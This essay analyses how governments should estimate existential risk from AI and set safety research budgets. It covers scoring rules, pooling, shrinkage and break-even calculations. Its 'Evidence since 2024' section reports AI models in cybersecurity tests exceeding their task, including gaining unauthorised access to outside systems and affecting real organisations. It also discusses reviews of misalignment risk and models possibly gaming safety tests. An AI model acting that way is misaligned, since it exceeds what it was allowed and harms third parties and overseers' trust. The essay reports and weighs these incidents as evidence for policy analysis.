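| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 |
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and a forecaster gives it 1 per cent. Her forecast is 10,000 times too high, but the event will almost certainly not happen, and she will then lose only about 0.01 points on the logarithmic score and 0.0001 on the Brier score. These penalties are too small to notice among her gains and losses on ordinary questions.

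Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little overestimating rare events affects a forecaster's score. Forecasters F and G answer different sets of questions, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except when it is below 1 per cent, in which case G says 1 per cent. G therefore overestimates the smallest risks, which is the fault that would matter for AI. For F to have a 95 per cent chance of scoring better than G, each must answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

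These numbers come from comparing F's average advantage with the effect of luck. If ε is G's floor, here 0.01, F and G differ on only a fraction ε of questions, and F's average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck makes individual scores vary far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Averaging over n questions reduces the effect of luck only by a factor of √n, so detecting the advantage requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) questions under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) under the Brier score.

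The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If both answer the same ones, chance affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts agree, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Under the logarithmic score, the difference per question then has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4. A 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead requires roughly 2.7 × 4/ε², or 108,000 questions. Under the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000. Only one in a hundred of these questions is about an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, so around a thousand questions about unlikely events account for the entire difference between the scores.

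A cruder check, which needs no scoring rule, is to count how many of the events that a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance have happened. If none of 300 independent events has happened by its deadline, her forecasts were probably too high, because if each event really had a 1 per cent chance, none would happen only about one time in twenty. For a forecaster who says 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, the same check takes about 800 events. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the difficulty when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". A forecasting institute could detect it within a few years if it asked enough questions about unlikely events.

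A test of forecasting skill could not include 800 events that resemble extinction from AI. A forecaster who had done well on unlikely coups and earthquakes might still be very bad at forecasting AI extinction, just as a good record on elections would not make someone's prediction of an alien landing convincing. The objection about skill is therefore the same as the objection about reference classes, and the large number of events needed for a test adds little to it.

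Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to give higher probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability receives an infinite penalty if it happens, whereas overestimates receive almost no penalty. They conclude that a forecaster with only a vague range in mind will score best by reporting its higher end.

Narayanan and Kapoor state more precisely in a footnote that a forecaster does best on both scores by reporting the mean of her range. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or one in a million. The median is 0.01 per cent and the mean is 0.34 per cent. They suggest that the median may better express what she believes. But the mean is the correct figure for setting a budget, because it is her overall probability that the event will happen, which the spending test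 requires.

Still, nearly all of the 0.34 per cent mean comes from the one-in-three weight she gave to the highest value. Reducing that weight to one in thirty would lower the mean to about 0.04 per cent, and she may have no better grounds for one weight than for the other. The upward push may also have been absent from the tournament, because its organisers paid participants for predicting one another's answers on the long-term questions. Narayanan and Kapoor see a different danger in that payment scheme. Now that the medians are public, the easiest way to predict other people's answers in a later tournament is to start from the old medians, so forecasts could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

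### What follows if the numbers are bad

The most common reply to the claim that nobody can defend any particular figure is that an estimate of 1 per cent with no sound basis may be too low as easily as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the known biases mostly push estimates upwards. Besides the scoring rules, they cite the self-selection of AI researchers and forecasters. They concede in a footnote that there are also reasons estimates might be too low, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out.

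The biases that titotal lists are more mixed, with some raising estimates and others lowering them. Some people think it modest to give an unfamiliar danger a few per cent. They might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years at 5 per cent, when the best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Other habits produce numbers that are too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming that he had to survive a series of stages, with a 50 per cent chance at each. Surviving one stage made surviving the next more likely, so multiplying the chances gave far too low a result. Many arguments that AI catastrophe is improbable have the same form, with a list of things that must all go wrong.

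The reply therefore succeeds against anyone who concludes that the risk is negligible just because the probability estimates are unreliable. Lowering the estimates requires a reason to think they are mostly too high, and the size of the reduction should depend on how good that reason is. Narayanan and Kapoor offer reasons of this kind, but they do not show that the errors are large enough to make the risk negligible.

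As part of their essay's policy advice, they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in a comment how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, although one can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing the size of the risk, and they promised a separate argument for the claim.

Another common reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still imply one by what they decide. Suppose a town council refuses to pay $10 million for the flood barrier that halves the chance of 1,000 deaths. If the flood were certain, the barrier would be worth $5 billion. By rejecting it, the council acts as though the chance of a flood were below 0.2 per cent ($10 million divided by $5 billion). The council may never have discussed that chance, but if it had believed the chance was 1 per cent and accepted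 the rest of the calculation, it would have built the barrier.

An outsider who computes an "implicit probability" from a budget is finding the probability that would make the budget sensible under one method, and may be wrong about what anybody believed. The council might have doubted that the barrier would work, had a better use for the money, or followed a rule against acting on unsupported estimates. The reply also doesn't help an official choose a number. It does show that leaving the budget alone is a choice with consequences and needs a defence as much as raising it does.

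The essay shows how hard it is to do without such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. There is no reference class for alien invasions, no theory of how often they happen and no forecaster with a record of predicting them. Ignoring them is sensible because they seem extremely unlikely, which is a vague subjective probability. So the lack of a method for estimating a danger's probability cannot by itself be the reason for ignoring it.

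Another reader raised a problem that would affect the published probabilities even if the forecasters were excellent. A forecast of AI catastrophe already takes into account what the forecaster expects people to do to prevent one. If astronomers expected to deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of a catastrophic impact near zero, but the asteroids would still need to be deflected. Forecasters cannot cleanly separate the risk of AI catastrophe from the effort to prevent it, because making a system do what its users want is also part of making a good product. The problem is smaller when judging a budget increase than when judging a whole budget, because an official considering an increase needs to know the risk that remains under present spending. But if forecasters gave low numbers because they expected governments to spend much more, using those numbers to argue against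 the spending would be circular.

### Restrictions and research budgets

Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case on the principle that a state owes reasons to the people it burdens. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The duty to justify a policy is greater when its burdens are heavy and when they fall on some people more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly. It would hurt the companies and researchers who build on such models, many of whom think the danger it is meant to prevent is imaginary.

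This principle is plausible, but it is a much stronger objection to a ban than to a research grant. A grant for testing AI systems does not stop anyone from building or releasing them. It does take money from taxpayers who may think the danger absurd, but nearly all public research is funded partly by people who may doubt its value, and few people believe that a state must persuade every reasonable taxpayer before it funds a telescope. The sums are also small. CAISI's $10 million comes to about 3 cents for each American resident, and a budget a hundred times as large would come to about $3. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it less critical that forecasts satisfy every reasonable person for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

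Their reason for ignoring underestimation also depends on the policy. They put the burden of proof on people with high estimates because those people want to restrict others' freedom. When the proposal is a larger research budget, an error in either direction does harm, so an official has no reason to examine only the biases that raise the estimates.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if governments believed in even a 1 per cent risk of a catastrophe with billions of lives at stake, they "should increase spending on AI x-risk mitigation by orders of magnitude" and consider drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They mention this to urge caution about the 1 per cent, not to argue for large budgets. Apart from a comparison with Pascal's wager, they hardly dispute the arithmetic of the spending test, so the disagreement is almost entirely about whether the probability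 should be used in it.

They recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of the risk and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Some safety spending, such as testing how well models can hack, easily meets this condition. Research on keeping control of systems far more capable than people is harder to defend this way, since much of it would be wasted if no such system ever became dangerous. But almost no insurance would meet the condition either. Sprinklers are a waste of money in a building with a negligible chance of fire, and people install them because they do not think the chance is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways suggested adding the opposite condition, that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A £60 million institute may meet the first condition but not the second.

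The two have since developed a broader position, which Narayanan outlines in his presentation *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world slowly, because products and users' habits take much longer to adapt than new methods take to invent. According to a critical summary, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal and to prepare for catastrophes mainly through resilience. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

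The best-known critics of the probabilities favour reducing uncertainty, which costs money. This gives governments a reason to fund research on AI risk even without a probability of catastrophe. It doesn't determine how much they should spend, but it conflicts with defending a small budget by citing poor evidence while spending very little to gather more.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later position adds a reason to think the risk is low, which their 2024 essay lacked. They argue that regulation and caution already limit how fast people adopt AI wherever mistakes are dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the counterexample of an influential website that had just released an untested update to its AI system, which declared itself "MechaHitler" and went on posting for hours. This was a chatbot, not a medical device, so the episode does not show that hospitals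 will be equally reckless. But the developers themselves decided that the update was not dangerous enough to need testing, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on people recognising dangerous uses in time. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which seems obviously true to those who hold it. They also ask how reliable people's evidence can be if one disappointing product changes their minds, a question that applies equally to people alarmed by one impressive product.

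### Evidence since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's beliefs about existential risk from AI. More evidence now exists, and some of it comes from the institutes whose budgets are in dispute. In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests.

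These incidents support weaker conclusions than the headlines suggested. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, objects that the word "rogue" attributes human motives to software and hides the practical questions. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. A model that attacks a target it was told is simulated may be following instructions. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The AISI case is harder to dismiss, because the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose. But they had also switched off the safeguards that ordinary users encounter, and nothing close to a catastrophe happened.

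Such evidence should raise the probability of catastrophe to the extent that the incidents were more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If they were twice as likely, a probability of 0.4 per cent becomes about 0.8 per cent. If careless test design would have produced them in either world, the probability hardly changes. Nobody has a good way to measure how much more likely the incidents were, so Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint applies to that estimate too. Still, the evidence lets people investigate part of the dispute, for example by repeating a test with better instructions to see whether the behaviour persists.

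Anthropic's public argument that its models are safe may be the most relevant example for a sceptic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, through a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This argument is less like a deduction than asteroid physics is, but more like one than a survey answer, and outsiders can challenge each claim separately.

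In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its July 2026 models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Having read the internal version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. The review was fairly light and based on that single document. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

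Both sides of the budget dispute can use this verdict. Independent reviewers thought the present risk low, which agrees with the forecasters who put little of the century's risk before 2030. But their judgement rests on the models' limited capabilities, so it can't be relied on once those capabilities grow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR has also changed its assessment of the risk from AI automating research and development as the evidence changed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed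 that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of these reviews gives a probability of AI catastrophe that could replace the survey figures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra works at METR and is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, so her agreement with them makes their shared view of the evidence somewhat more credible. However, she draws the opposite practical conclusion, that researchers should produce much more evidence. METR does this kind of research,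 so she might be expected to say this, but the conclusion also follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's call to reduce uncertainty.

Relying on the new evidence also conflicts with their principle of public justification. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. A minister who raised a budget because of that assessment could tell voters what METR had concluded but not show them most of the reasons. A public institute that runs its own tests is freer to publish the results, as AISI did in August with its report on the 43 runs, although its American counterpart no longer does so.

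## Lowering a probability to allow for doubt

An official who believes the published probabilities are mostly too high still has to decide how far to lower them. Two officials with the same doubts about the same survey can reach estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand because one averages probabilities and the other averages their logarithms.

### Averaging a low figure and a high one

Suppose the official's own view is that AI has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament said 3 per cent, and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are right and she is wrong. The obvious way to combine the figures is a weighted average:

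**0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.**

Nearly all of this comes from the experts' figure. If she changed her own estimate to one in a trillion, or to zero, the answer would still be 0.3 per cent. To reach three in a million, she would have to give the experts less than one chance in 10,000 of being right. That much confidence that they are wrong fits poorly with her complaint that nobody knows the probability. Critics of small budgets rely on this arithmetic when they argue that even heavily discounted probabilities matter.

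The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 3 per cent becomes 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031. The official raises each figure's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

**0.000001^0.9 × 0.031^0.1 ≈ 0.0000028.**

That is about three in a million, a thousand times lower than the weighted average. The method in effect averages the number of zeros, so the low figure now dominates. If she changed her estimate to one in a trillion, the pooled figure would fall to about one in 90 billion. If she changed it to zero, the pooled figure would be zero whatever the experts thought.

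A weighted average is correct when the figures describe rival possibilities, one of which is true. Suppose a batch of fuses is equally likely to come from a good factory, where 1 in 100 fails, or a bad one, where 49 in 100 fail. The chance that a fuse from the batch fails is 25 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives 9 per cent, which is wrong. An engineer who tested one fuse from each of a thousand such batches would see about 250 failures.

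Geometric pooling suits cases where several people have judged the same question and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If three of them answer 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, geometric pooling gives about 1 in 100, which is a sensible guess at the figure they are all trying to estimate. The plain average, 3.7 per cent, mostly reflects the highest answer. Geometric pooling also responds consistently to new evidence, since evidence that doubles everyone's odds doubles the pooled odds. Its defenders cite two large comparisons in which it beat both the plain average and the median. Those comparisons had to use questions with known answers, however, and even defenders recommend the plain average for combining models that contradict one another.

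The official's doubt looks more like the case of the fuses, because she said that the experts might be right and she might be wrong, and those are two rival possibilities. She could instead treat both figures as noisy readings of one quantity, but the answer would then depend almost entirely on her one in a million, so that figure would need as much justification as the experts' 3 per cent.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

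The best-known attempt to lower AI risk estimates by statistics alone is "Dissolving AI Risk", an essay entered in a prize competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation. It builds on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) divides the path to catastrophe into six steps. Roughly, the steps are that (1) people become able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, (2) they have strong incentives to build them, (3) safe systems are much harder to make than dangerous ones, (4) people release some that seek power in harmful ways, (5) people fail to stop those systems from permanently disempowering humanity, and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the steps to get about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, and later raised this estimate to about 10 per cent.

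The essay reports a survey of 42 people, recruited through online forums where concern about AI is common, who gave their own probabilities for each step. The questions set no deadline and assumed that someone would build the AI. Multiplying the typical answers gave an 18.7 per cent chance that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity. A computer simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the results was 1.6 per cent.

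A chain of steps produces this lopsided pattern because one very low answer makes the product very small, and a very high answer to another step cannot offset it. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent multiply to about 1.3 per cent, and adding a sixth step at 100 per cent leaves that unchanged.

The method comes from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. In the paper, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord pointed out that the average number of civilisations can be high even when there is a good chance of none. If a coin toss decided between ten billion civilisations and zero, the average would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

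The analogy with the Fermi paradox doesn't hold for setting a budget. In the Fermi paradox, the average is a number of civilisations, and the quantity of interest is the chance that this number is zero. Each simulated result in the essay is already a probability of catastrophe. Someone who considers the results equally likely to be correct should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at their plain mean, 9.65 per cent, just as with the fuses.

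In reply to a critic, the author also gave results from multiplying each respondent's own six answers, without mixing in other people's. Comparing the two sets of results separates the effect of the simulation from the effect of the averaging rule.

| Method | Plain mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

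Mixing the answers cuts the plain mean by a little under half. Most of the reduction comes from the averaging rule, which lowers the result by a factor of six or more in either row.

Mixing also needs a defence, because it assumes that a person's errors on different steps are unrelated. One critic imagined two people, an optimist who gives each of six steps 10 per cent and a pessimist who gives each 99 per cent. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94 per cent, which average 47 per cent. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the average to 2.6 per cent, although neither person has changed her mind. If the pessimist turned out to be wrong about the first step, one would surely trust her less on the other five. The author checked whether the 42 respondents' answers were correlated across steps, found fairly modest correlations, and accepted that these might be lowering the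 result by about half.

Erik Jenner objected to multiplying the probabilities of six steps, because this tends to give too low an answer, as it did in Nate Silver's forecast for Trump. Surveying many people makes this worse, Jenner argued, because some of them avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, and a few such answers are enough to lower the result. A model that listed six things which must all go right would raise the answer, and Jenner thought that result would be equally untrustworthy. The essay's author merged some of the steps and the geometric mean barely changed, but the shorter model still multiplied a series of probabilities, which was what Jenner had objected to.

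"Dissolving AI Risk" does not argue for doing nothing. Its author thought that most safety work that was cost-effective before the essay would remain so, and wanted funders to spend much more on finding out whether our world is one of the dangerous ones.

### Shrinkage

A sceptic has a better method than either kind of averaging. *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is its classic statement. He illustrates it with a website that ranks beers. A new beer with a single five-star review is probably not the best in the world, so the site adds ten imaginary reviews at its overall average of 3.66. One five-star review then gives a score of about 3.8, and a hundred give almost 4.9. Statisticians call this method shrinkage. It moves an estimate towards what one believed before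 seeing it, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is.

The earlier belief is the *prior*. If the prior and the errors in the estimate both follow bell curves, the rule is

**adjusted estimate = (*m*/τ² + *x*/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²),**

where *m* is the centre of the prior, τ its standard deviation, *x* the new estimate and σ the typical size of its error. What remains uncertain afterwards has a variance of 1 ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

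Karnofsky objected to the habit of multiplying an estimate by 10 per cent or 1 per cent and calling the result conservative. He argued that the right reduction depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart they are, and that an arbitrary round number reflects none of these. He objected equally to arguments of the form "even if there is a 90 per cent chance that I am wrong", and found an example in a paper by Ord. The official's weighted average has the same form.

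When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, the calculation works better on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a power of ten. Suppose the official's prior for extinction by 2100 is centred on 1 in 100,000, or −5, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The published figure is 3 per cent, or −1.52, and she thinks such figures are typically wrong by two powers of ten. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of ¼, so she moves a fifth of the way from −5 to −1.52. She arrives at −4.30, which is 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000.

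This figure is the median of her new beliefs, so she thinks the true risk is as likely to be above it as below it. She remains very unsure, with a standard deviation of 0.89 powers of ten. On an ordinary scale, the high possibilities are much further from the median than the low ones, so they pull the mean up to about 0.04 per cent, eight times the median. Shrinkage therefore cuts the published figure by a factor of 600 if she reports the median, but by only about 70 if she reports the mean.

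Decisions based on expected value need the mean probability, not the median, for the same reason that insurers do. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouses. The yearly chance of fire is 1 in 100,000 in 990 of them and 5 per cent in the other ten, but the insurer can't tell which ten. Premiums based on the median warehouse would cover one fire every 100 years, when the insurer should expect about one every two years. The mean also matters when there is only one warehouse, as in humanity's case. An owner who can't tell which kind he has faces a yearly chance of fire of about 0.05 per cent, fifty times the median.

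The mean can still mislead when the spending test multiplies it by a relative risk reduction. If the ten dangerous warehouses are full of fireworks that no sprinkler could put out, sprinklers will prevent almost none of the expected fires. Similarly, an AI safety programme would achieve less than expected if most of the mean came from scenarios in which nobody could have controlled the AI. It would achieve more than expected if most of the mean came from scenarios in which safety work helps most.

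Karnofsky also applied his formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens enormous harm to anyone who refuses. He assumed that the values of ordinary actions cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a claimed value of *X* carries an error of about the same size. The adjusted value is then *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* rises above 1. A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger threat deserves less attention.

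This result doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe. The mugger's threat is enormous because he made up the number of victims, whereas anyone can look up the number of people alive. The doubtful quantity in the spending test is a probability, which cannot exceed 1. If the noise is a fixed number of powers of ten, as in the official's calculation, a higher published figure always leads to a higher adjusted one. In a reply beneath the post, Ord agreed with shrinking estimates but said that bell-shaped priors, even on a logarithmic scale, were wrong for cases like the mugger's and the one in his paper.

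One of Karnofsky's practical rules supports the other side. He puts more weight on a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, and GiveWell developed the point in a later post about examining a charity from different angles. In the official's calculation, four independent estimates of 3 per cent would halve the noise to one power of ten and raise her mean from 0.04 to 0.2 per cent. But AI forecasters read one another's work and many belong to the same community, so four panels may provide little more evidence than one.

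### Picking the biggest risk from a list

Sceptics have a further reason to think that the estimate for AI in particular is too high. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that if one ranks several options by noisy estimates and picks the best, that option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. With three equally good options, the highest estimate will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and with a hundred options by about 2.5. AI attracts attention because people ranked it near the top of their lists of threats, and the threats near the top are disproportionately ones that people overestimated.

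*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) simulates a researcher who ranks 100 threats, to see how large the effect might be. The true probabilities followed a power law starting at 1 in 10 million, in which threats ten times as likely are ten times as rare. Each estimate was typically off by a factor of 100, a figure based on how widely experts disagree. In one run, the top threat had an estimated 6.64 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002 per cent. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was more than 50,000-fold.

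A commenter replied that the choice of parameters fully explains the result, because nearly all the true risks in the simulation lie within two powers of ten of one another while the errors span about eight, so the errors decide the ranking. titotal answered with a milder version of the simulation, with more varied true risks and a typical error of one and a half powers of ten. The median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. Others objected that people had worried about AI long before anyone ranked it against other threats. titotal had anticipated a similar objection and argued that forecasters get asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody had already ranked AI highly.

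But the figure of 50,000 is a median, and a budget depends on the mean. The table gives the median and the mean under several sets of assumptions, all applied to the same published figure of 3 per cent. The last two rows use the power laws and errors from titotal's original and milder simulations. All the calculations rule out probabilities above 100 per cent.

| Prior for the true risk | Typical error, in powers of ten | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
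|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 1 in 100,000, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Centred on 1 in a million, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.0008% | 0.007% |
| Centred on 1 in 10,000, standard deviation 1 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| Centred on 1 in 100,000, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| Centred on 1 in 100,000, standard deviation 2 | 2 | 0.05% | 1.9% |
| Power law, original version | 2 | 0.00004% | 0.002% |
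| Power law, milder version | 1.5 | 0.009% | 0.7% |

Under titotal's original assumptions, the published figure is almost 80,000 times the median but only about 1,600 times the mean. In the milder version, it is only about four times the mean. The ranking needs no separate correction, because a prior that correctly describes the whole list of threats already allows for it.

The means in the table differ by a factor of about a thousand, and much of that comes from the width of the prior. Doubling the standard deviation from one power of ten to two, with the same centre, raises the mean from 0.04 to 1.9 per cent, not far short of the figure the sceptic set out to discount. A prior that wide has a mean of about 0.7 per cent before she looks at any survey, because it gives a little probability to very high risks. The result therefore depends mostly on how much probability she gives to those risks,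 about which she has the least evidence.

### Where the prior comes from

The beer website can calculate its average from millions of reviews. There is no such list of AI catastrophes, and every substitute is open to argument. Humanity's long survival shows that natural disasters rarely kill everyone, but it is weak evidence about a new technology. Past predictions of doom have all failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be here to count it. Threats that scientists can measure, such as asteroids, have low probabilities, but AI may not resemble them. Narayanan and Kapoor used the same disputes over reference classes against the published probabilities, and these disputes are just as damaging to a prior of 1 in 100,000.

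Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't usefully state the right prior for charities, and he preferred an openly declared intuition to a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for him and later co-founded Anthropic, commented that the adjustment is useful for showing that naive estimates mislead, but much harder to use in an actual computation. Coverage Critic (2019) discusses this remedy under the heading of "wrong-way reductions", fixes that replace a hard problem with a harder one. By then Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith would write his study of AI risk, so he evidently distrusted literal estimates without ignoring the danger.

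The philosopher David Thorstad is a prominent defender of a very low starting point. In his blog series "Exaggerating the Risks", he argues that estimates of threats to humanity can be orders of magnitude too high, that the evidence for them is sometimes very slim, and that people tend to end up worrying about the dangers that are hardest to examine. If he is right that estimates were too high for the threats that can be examined, that is some evidence that they are too high for the rest. But a list of exaggerated risks will overstate people's general tendency to exaggerate unless it also includes the risks they underestimated.

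Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), another of Thorstad's posts, argues against the reply that even a 1 per cent chance of enormous stakes is enough to justify action. People can invent strong claims about the future without limit, and most of these claims exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. His example is the claim that everyone will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He concludes that a strong claim should get a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who wants a higher one must argue for it.

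He is right that saying "surely at least 1 per cent" does not justify a 1 per cent probability. His argument is strongest against *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future matter most. The versions he criticises need several claims to be true together, including that existential risk is high now, will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. The spending test needs only the claim about present danger, because it counts only people who are already alive. That claim is also much less specific than the one about compulsory carols, which has no evidence to support it. Thousands of researchers who build the technology have given the claim about present danger more than a trivial probability, though their opinion may be poor evidence.

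Richard Yetter Chappell, the philosopher Thorstad was criticising, replied that reasonable people start with different views about what is implausible, and that Thorstad would be "stacking the deck" if he treated his own starting point as the default. He added that people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. Neither the two philosophers nor the official has a neutral starting point.

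She also risks counting the same doubts twice. The beer site's reviewers report how much they liked a beer without adjusting for how good beers usually are, but forecasters are supposed to make a similar adjustment themselves. A superforecaster who says 0.38 per cent has probably already considered how rarely predictions of doom come true, and shrinking that figure towards a prior based on the same fact would count it twice. Shrinkage is easier to justify for survey answers that researchers gave in a few minutes, and for the estimates of people who first became interested in AI because they found it alarming.

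Disputing a particular step in the case for catastrophe avoids the trouble with priors, because other people can check the objection. Many arguments for AI catastrophe assume that systems with very different goals would all seek power, since power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds that none of the leading defences of this assumption supports a version strong enough for the argument to work. An official he persuades should lower her probability for that step. But the failure of those defences doesn't show that the assumption is false, and people could use AI to kill on a vast scale even if no system ever sought power for itself. In a chain like Carlsmith's, halving the probability of one step halves the result. To get from 3 per cent to 0.003 per cent by disputing a single step, she would need grounds for thinking that step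 is a thousand times less likely than the forecasters supposed.

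## Finding the probability at which a larger budget breaks even

An official whose discounted probability could be wrong by a factor of a thousand may do better to start with a budget and work out the break-even probability, at which the budget's expected benefit equals its cost. She then asks only whether she thinks the risk is higher than that. Security analysts use this method when nobody can say how likely an attack is. For example, RAND's *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* applies it to a proposed rule on the documents travellers must show at US land borders, because the available data and methods could not support an ordinary estimate of the rule's benefits.

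### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley make the best-known case for larger budgets in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from an assumed reduction in risk and calculate whether its benefits justify the cost. Their example is a ten-year American programme, costing $400 billion, against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that the programme would lower the chance of one during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. They convert this reduction into a dollar value in four steps.

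1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of them. If Americans are as exposed as everyone else, the programme lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million for each death prevented, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

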